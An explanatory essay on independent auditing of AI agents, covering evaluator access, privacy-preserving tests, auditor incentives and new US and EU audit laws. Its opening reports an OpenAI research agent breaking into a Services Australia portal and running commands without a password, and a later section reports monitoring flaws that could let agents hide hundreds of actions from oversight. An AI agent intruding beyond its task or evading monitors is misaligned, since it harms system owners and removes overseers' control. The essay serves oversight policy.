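On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

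| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |

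The email arrived 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI had documented it. The agency's staff first saw the email a day later. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI attributes the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's inquiry would examine why its own systems had not detected the break-in.

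In its email, OpenAI said the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. It had also read parts of program files and settings, and had created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes ministers who described the damage as minor. The agent may also have visited three other government sites, but it obtained only public information from them.

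OpenAI's account may well be accurate, but it comes from the party that caused the breach. OpenAI's records could show what its agent sent and received. Investigators would need the agency's logs to find out whether anyone else had used the same weakness, or whether the server had done something the agent never saw. An agency that deletes its server logs after 60 days would have lost the entries for 19 June by 18 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI's email arrived.

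The agency's logs are also limited, because they might include an intruder's instructions but no evidence that an AI agent sent them, let alone whose agent it was. So the firm with the invoices should keep its own dated copies of what it sends the agent, what the agent sends back and what the bank pays. It should keep them for at least as long as the supplier might take to discover and report a fault, which in this case was nearly three months.

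### Evaluators inside the companies

The Hugging Face investigators arrived after the damage was done. In September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies as a regular practice. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman pledged on 12 September to do the same.

From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood examined the software that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

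In October, the companies and the evaluators were still negotiating over who would control publication. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

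Later that month, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company gave up its right to block METR's publications. It may still ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. By contrast, SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

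The arrangement at Anthropic is the closest anyone has come to the September proposal. Its obvious weakness is that the team is small. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people cannot audit such a company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Krell may have an interest in saying this because he sells security services, but the Hugging Face investigators ran into the same problem with a single incident.

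OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms.

| Evaluator | Task | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; they can publish what staff tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently |
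| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall well short of Altman's pledge, which Thezvi takes to mean access like an employee's. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, they can speak only to certain staff, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe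 they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

The METR assessment covers training, so it may fill a gap left by the August investigation. Apollo had argued in July that outsiders need to see intermediate versions of a model, its training data and the developer's response to warning signs, because bad behaviour can appear during training and be hidden by the time of release. All this work concerns only one part of the agent used by the firm with the invoices, the model. None of the evaluators will look at the supplier's memory store or at how the agent treats supplier B.

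### Other people's data

An auditor who inspected the memory store would find other people's information there. The invoice agent's memory might include suppliers' bank details, complaints about named staff and the contents of private emails. These people have not agreed to an audit and may never hear of it. The provider also has secrets, and the auditor has to keep the probes secret from the provider. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing companies' private models, argues that effective outside evaluation requires privacy on both sides, and that existing methods protect the evaluator's privacy especially poorly.

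The simplest answer is redaction, in which the provider removes private details and gives the auditor the rest. This can work for establishing who acted, because an auditor can check a signed payment without reading the agent's notes about staff. It works less well for drift, because a memory with all customer data removed might leave the auditor little to read. By contrast, Anthropic's agreement with METR lets the company ask for customer data to be removed from publications, but METR can still read it. Replacing each name in the memory with a consistent code would help, since the auditor could still see that one supplier had stopped getting a second check. But the provider would decide what to remove, and could also remove evidence of anything it wanted to hide.

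In an on-site inspection, the auditor reads the full record at the company's premises and takes away only approved notes. In the pilot at OpenAI, staff accompanied the evaluators and the computers never left the building. Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting the most sensitive material to part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. On-site inspection suits a search for causes because auditors can follow a lead from a log to the code and then to the engineer who wrote it. It still exposes private data, though to fewer people, and nobody outside can repeat the analysis later.

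Protected hardware can let an auditor run a test without either side seeing the other's material. In the summer of 2026, AVERI used it to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, on safety prompts that Google could not read. Both sides approved the code that would run. The encrypted prompts and the encrypted model then went into a protected area of a Google computer, where the model answered the prompts. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software, describes these in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* as the first such tests of a company's private model. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports an earlier trial in which Anthropic supplied an open model as a stand-in.

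Approving the code was the difficult step, because each side's code contained trade secrets. According to MINT Research, the solution was to split the code into small pieces and let the hidden ones call only functions on an approved list, none of which could reach the network. AVERI could then approve code it couldn't read, knowing that the code couldn't send the prompts out.

The pilot did not fully achieve this. AVERI accepted that some of Google's code stayed outside the scheme, because rebuilding the whole model from open components was too much work. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the privacy of both sides as cryptographically verified, but AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent not to read the prompts. The protection added less than 5% to the computing, by an estimate based on the chip maker's measurements. Legal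 agreements and code review were a larger burden.

The pilot tested a model without stored memory. For the invoice agent, the protected area would also need to hold the memory, dummy tools and the auditor's invoices, and it would release only totals, such as the number of supplier B's bills that the agent paid without a second check. If the agent's supplier rents the model from another company, that company would need to take part. The agent's supplier could also load a cleaned-up memory, so the software should compare the memory's hash with one that an outside witness signed before the audit. The auditor would also need limits, since they could use a probe to ask the agent for someone's bank details. Approving the output format in advance would keep the answer inside the protected area.

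Once set up, such a test would take little work to repeat every month, while an inspection requires staff and travel each time. But if supplier B's total jumped in June, somebody would still have to read the memory in plain text to find the note of 9 March and ask who put it there.

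## Who appoints, pays and checks the auditor

The supplier would naturally choose the auditor who reads the invoice agent's memory, because it has the files and a reason to want a certificate. In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors. The best evidence of how this affects audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat trial

Gujarat has required audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hired a private firm, which was supposed to measure emissions on three visits a year. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking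 all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. Their trial covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. At the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks.

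In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make a false report, which implies a rate of about 6%. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

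Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the false reports had more to do with the terms of the job than with which firm did it.

The researchers also tried more frequent government inspections. In preliminary results from *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the trial's funder, doubling inspections from about two to four a year led to more citations for violations but no significant fall in pollution. The researchers suggest that the threat of a penalty was still several steps away from the inspection. An accurate audit of the invoice agent could also have little effect if nobody has to act on it.

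The trial tested the new terms as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the terms depend on each other. If plants could choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even if someone repeated their readings. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe.

The comparison with AI agents is also imperfect. The regulator in Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, while behavioural drift has neither. The regulator could also order a plant's electricity cut off, and the only comparable threat to the invoice agent's supplier is losing customers. The old audits were also so unreliable that they left a lot of room for improvement. The trial is strong evidence that appointment and pay affect honesty, but the 80% figure may not carry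 over to AI agents.

### Ratings paid for by the issuer

Credit rating agencies are in some ways a closer comparison, because a rating, like a drift score, depends on judgment. Many agencies charge the companies whose bonds they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

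They also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold to investors. The agency's surveillance team made more accurate judgments than its more business-oriented ratings team, and the differences between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Lack of skill is a poor explanation, since the agency employed people who could do better. Neither study assigned payment at random, so other differences may explain part of the results.

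Charging investors can let some of them benefit without paying. Similarly, if one customer of the invoice agent's supplier pays for an audit and shares the result, the other customers get it free. Each customer therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay, and if none does, the supplier may end up paying.

### Choosing and paying a drift auditor

The firm with the invoices is better placed than the supplier to appoint the auditor, because it loses money if the agent has drifted. But the manager who bought the agent may not want to learn that the purchase was a mistake, and a single customer may lack the bargaining power to make the supplier open its memory store to an auditor. Several customers could instead agree on a list of qualified auditors and pick one at random. The supplier's contract would have to give that auditor access.

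The fee should be fixed in advance and high enough to cover the work. If an auditor offers to test an agent for less than the probes cost to run, it probably doesn't intend to run them all. But a fixed fee is not enough if the supplier decides whether to rehire the auditor.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $5,000 on each annual audit, and the supplier normally has a 90% chance of renewing the contract. The auditor can expect

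0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

more audits from this client. Now suppose an unfavourable report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 40%, after which the chance returns to 90%. The expected number of future audits falls to

0.4 × (1 + 9) = 4

The auditor lost five audits, worth $25,000 in profit, because it reported honestly, even though nobody offered a bribe or tied the fee to the result. If customers paid from a common pool and chose the next auditor at random, honest reporting would not cause this loss.

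### Other work, publication and length of service

A drift auditor should not sell the supplier memory software or help it adjust its agents, because the auditor would then have more to lose from an unfavourable report and could end up reviewing its own work. Gifts are harder to classify as conflicts of interest. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators computing credits they needed for the investigation, and nothing suggests the credits changed their conclusions. But an auditor that depends on free credits from the companies it examines has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Customers could instead pay for the computing from the same pool that covers the audit fee.

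The auditor should send its report straight to the firm. If the supplier controls publication, it can hire three auditors and show customers only the best report. The supplier does need to protect bank details and trade secrets, which it could do through redaction terms like those Anthropic agreed with METR.

Gujarat's three-year limit on how long an auditor serves, a popular remedy, did not stop false reports. A new auditor that hopes for three years of fees has much the same incentive as the old one. According to Duflo and colleagues, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was passed, three former chairmen of the US financial markets regulator testified in favour of mandatory rotation, but Congress did not adopt it.

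Rotation can also make drift harder to measure, because a new auditor may use different probes, whose results can't be compared with January's. A fixed, non-renewable term of perhaps three years would be a reasonable compromise. The outgoing auditor would hand over the secret probes and the baseline results, and both auditors would test the agent once in the same week.

### Checking the auditor's work

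In Gujarat, a median of ten days passed between an audit and the repeat audit. That would be too long for an agent that edits its memory twice a session. The second tester would need the same frozen copy of the agent, with the hash of its memory recorded during the first test. Otherwise the auditor could blame any difference between the two results on a change in the agent.

Repeating a fifth of the audits would catch most habitual cheats. If an auditor falsifies k reports and a repeat always reveals a false one, the chance of catching it at least once is

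1 − 0.8ᵏ

If a randomly chosen 20% of an auditor's reports are re-checked, the chance that the sample includes at least one false report is 20% if the auditor has filed one, 67% if it has filed five and 89% if it has filed ten. An auditor that cheats only once, for its largest client, will probably not be caught, so the sample should include more of the audits with the most money at stake.

Random variation between repeat tests makes small errors harder to catch. If two testers each run 1,000 probes and the refusal rate is 3%, the difference between their measured rates has a standard error of about 0.76 percentage points. If an auditor consistently understates the change by half a point, a single repeat will not show it. Over 25 repeats, the standard error of the average difference falls to about 0.15 points, which is small enough to reveal a half-point error. This assumes that chance affects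 each probe independently, so in practice it might take more repeats. The bonus formula in Gujarat also used an average, taking the difference between each auditor's readings and the repeats, in standard deviations, and averaging it over nine pollutants.

The auditor should also face a penalty for careless work. One option is to make it liable to the firm for the resulting losses, for example if it skips supplier B's invoices after agreeing to test them. It should not be liable every time an agent drifts, because even a good test misses some changes, and few auditors would accept that risk. Capping its liability at several times its fee would still make skipping tests expensive. The other option is a body that can bar the auditor from working. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created such a body for auditors of US public companies, with powers to investigate and fine them.

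### What Illinois and California require

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires them only of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Cathedral is far below this size, and the invoice agent's supplier probably is too.

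The audit checks whether the developer has followed its own published plan for "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The harm from an agent that stops double-checking one supplier would be far below that threshold.

California's governor signed two AI audit laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a public designation for expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. The framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state's Government Operations Agency then has until January 2028 to write the criteria. AB 1405 requires anyone who sells a "covered" AI audit to register from 2029. The table uses the enacted texts in GovBuddy's *SB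 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | The largest developers' models | Any AI system or model, voluntarily | Any AI system or model, if the audit concerns controls needed to comply with state law |
| Who selects the auditor | The developer | Left open | Left open |
| Who pays | The developer may, but not according to the result | The assessed company may, at market rates and not according to the result | Left open, though "reasonable compensation" is allowed |
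| Other ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No dependence on the assessed company in operations or management | No audit of the auditor's own work, and no interest that would impair independence |
| Who publishes | The developer, with redactions | No duty to publish audits | No duty to publish; the report goes to the audited company |
| Limit on reappointment | None | None | None |
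| Who repeats a sample | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Sanction for the auditor | None in the audit rules | Loss of designation | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |

AB 1405 is the strictest about conflicts of interest. A registered auditor may not evaluate a system that it materially designed or operated for the audited company. For example, a memory provider could not register and then audit the store it runs for the invoice agent's supplier. Anyone who worked for the company on the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. But an auditor's staff can take a job with the company as soon as the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait a year.

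The definition of a covered audit leaves a large gap. A test of whether an invoice agent still checks supplier B twice would probably not qualify, because no California law appears to require that check. A provider could therefore keep selling "drift audits" of its own records without registering. SB 813 would let a qualified drift auditor seek the state's designation, but it would not require any company to use one.

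None of the three laws stops the audited company from choosing its auditor. The bans on fees that depend on the result are useful, but an auditor who reports honestly still loses $25,000 in renewals. Under these laws, auditors would be in roughly the same position as Gujarat's auditors under the old system, but with better rules on conflicts of interest.

Another weakness in Illinois is that the developer decides what to redact from the published report, though it must describe its reasons as far as it safely can. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Developers can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and up to $3 million for later ones.

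DLA Piper reports that a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the US government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. The developers would still hire the auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of whether a similar system would work.

### The White House accord, the EU and AIUC-1

The accord that Donald Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 also provides for outside auditors. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that appointed a friendly auditor, or none, would face no penalty under it. The companies that signed are large developers and the chip maker Nvidia. The accord does not cover memory services or the many small companies that build agents on other firms' models.

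The EU's rules are also about large models. Unlike the American arrangements, the AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, so the developer does not choose who examines it. The accompanying voluntary code of practice is weaker. It asks developers to bring in qualified outside evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, but developers select the evaluators themselves and may go without if they have searched and found nobody suitable. A memory provider that trains no such model has no duty under these provisions.

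AIUC-1, a private certification standard, is the only one of these arrangements written specifically for AI agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines certification with insurance. An accredited auditor examines the company that offers the agent, and technical tests continue at least quarterly while the certificate is valid. This would suit the invoice agent better than an annual audit of a model developer. But the tests cover faults such as unsafe tool calls and data leaks, so an agent could pass them in both January and June while becoming more lenient with one supplier.

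The company that wants the certificate still pays for it. Insurance could offset this conflict of interest, because an insurer that certifies unreliable agents will have to pay more claims. The incentive to certify carefully is strongest if the body that sets the standard also pays the claims. If it only arranges cover with another insurer, it earns money from each new customer and loses little when an agent fails.

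### Validators on a blockchain

Some developers would rather not appoint auditors. ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in 2025, sets up three public registries where strangers can look up an agent. One records identities, another collects feedback from clients, and the third stores validation results. The agent's owner or operator requests validation by naming a validator and posting a hash of the material to be checked. The validator might rerun the agent's task, or check a cryptographic proof or a hardware attestation. It then replies with a score from 0 to 100.

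The public record makes it harder to hide a bad result. But the owner still picks the validator, as the plants did in Gujarat, and can pick one known for high scores. The standard leaves payment and penalties to whatever scheme the validator belongs to. Such a scheme could require validators to put down a deposit, which they would lose if they gave a false score. Someone would still have to establish that the score was false, which is hard when the score is a judgment about drift rather than the result of arithmetic.

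Using several validators helps if their mistakes are independent. If each of three validators is wrong 10% of the time, a majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If all three validators use the same language model as a judge, they may make the same mistakes, and the majority could be wrong nearly 10% of the time. Paying validators for agreeing with the majority makes this worse, because their safest answer is the one they expect the others to give.

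Collusion is also a risk, because one person can run many validators under different names. If a scheme draws five validators at random from a pool of 100, and one operator secretly controls 30 of the pool, that operator will have a majority on the panel about 16% of the time. Requiring a deposit from each validator makes the attack more expensive, but also favours whoever has the most money.

In experiments published in the journal *Information* in 2026, Furno and Loia found that authenticated observers could still submit false assessments. Someone has to repeat the test to detect these false reports. A good reputation is also limited evidence of honesty, since a validator can be honest about a hundred small payments and lie about a large one.

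Blockchain validators are most useful for checks that anyone can repeat exactly, such as whether a memory file matches its seal. The invoice agent's drift test requires secret probes and access to private memory, which the firm could not make public. A scheme could restrict the work to a few approved validators, but somebody would have to approve them, so the firm would again face the problem of appointing auditors.

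### Cost, expertise and false reassurance

Cost is the most common objection to this kind of oversight. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the state agency estimated an earlier version of the register would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year. The enacted law lets the agency charge auditors fees to cover its reasonable costs, and the auditors will presumably pass these fees on to their clients. A small memory provider might not be able to afford a full audit.

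Customers of the same supplier could reduce what each pays by sharing an audit. If a drift audit costs $20,000 and 50 customers split it, each pays $400. Repeating a fifth of all audits adds about $80 each, assuming a repeat costs as much as the original. The better audits in the Gujarat trial were also fairly inexpensive. Their flat fee was 21,000 rupees, or a little over $400 at the time, above the roughly 24,000 rupees that plants had been paying per audit. Sharing works less well when a supplier's customers all use heavily customised agents, because each agent needs its own probes. Those customers could save money by testing only the decisions that could cost them most.

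A shortage of experts is a more serious obstacle. Random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the trial's first year, but very few organisations have investigated AI agents from inside the companies that run them. Strict conflict-of-interest rules shrink the pool further, because many of the people who understand these systems have worked for a large developer.

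The skills needed to test an invoice agent are less rare, though. The auditor needs somebody who can recognise a doubtful invoice, somebody who can design the test and calculate replication variance, and a programmer to set up the frozen copy. An accounting firm could probably assemble this team, and AB 1405 already allows for licensed accountants who follow their own professional rules. Even with only three qualified auditors, a lottery would prevent the supplier from choosing the most lenient one.

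At a July 2025 hearing on AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce objected that AI auditing has no settled standards, according to Citizen Portal's AI-written summary, *Committee advances bill to register third-party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). The objection has some merit. An earlier version of SB 813 would have gone further by creating a commission to publish standards for AI audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted law instead requires the agency to identify and consider existing standards. A standard for drift could start with simple requirements that don't depend on auditors agreeing on an ideal drift score, such as publishing the plan's hash in advance and reporting the replication variance.

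An audit can also do harm by making people less careful. Gujarat had certified auditors, signed reports and severe penalties on paper, yet anyone who trusted a pollution reading below the limit could easily have been wrong. California's SB 813 may add to this risk, because a company sued over harm from its AI can cite an audit that followed the recognised standards as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. This is fair to a company that paid for a thorough audit, but it also gives companies more reason to seek a lenient one.

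The California laws require the state to publish a notice that it does not endorse the auditors or systems involved, but few customers will read it. As a more practical safeguard, AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. If the invoice agent's supplier offers a certificate, the firm should first ask for that list to find out whether the auditor tested supplier B's invoices.
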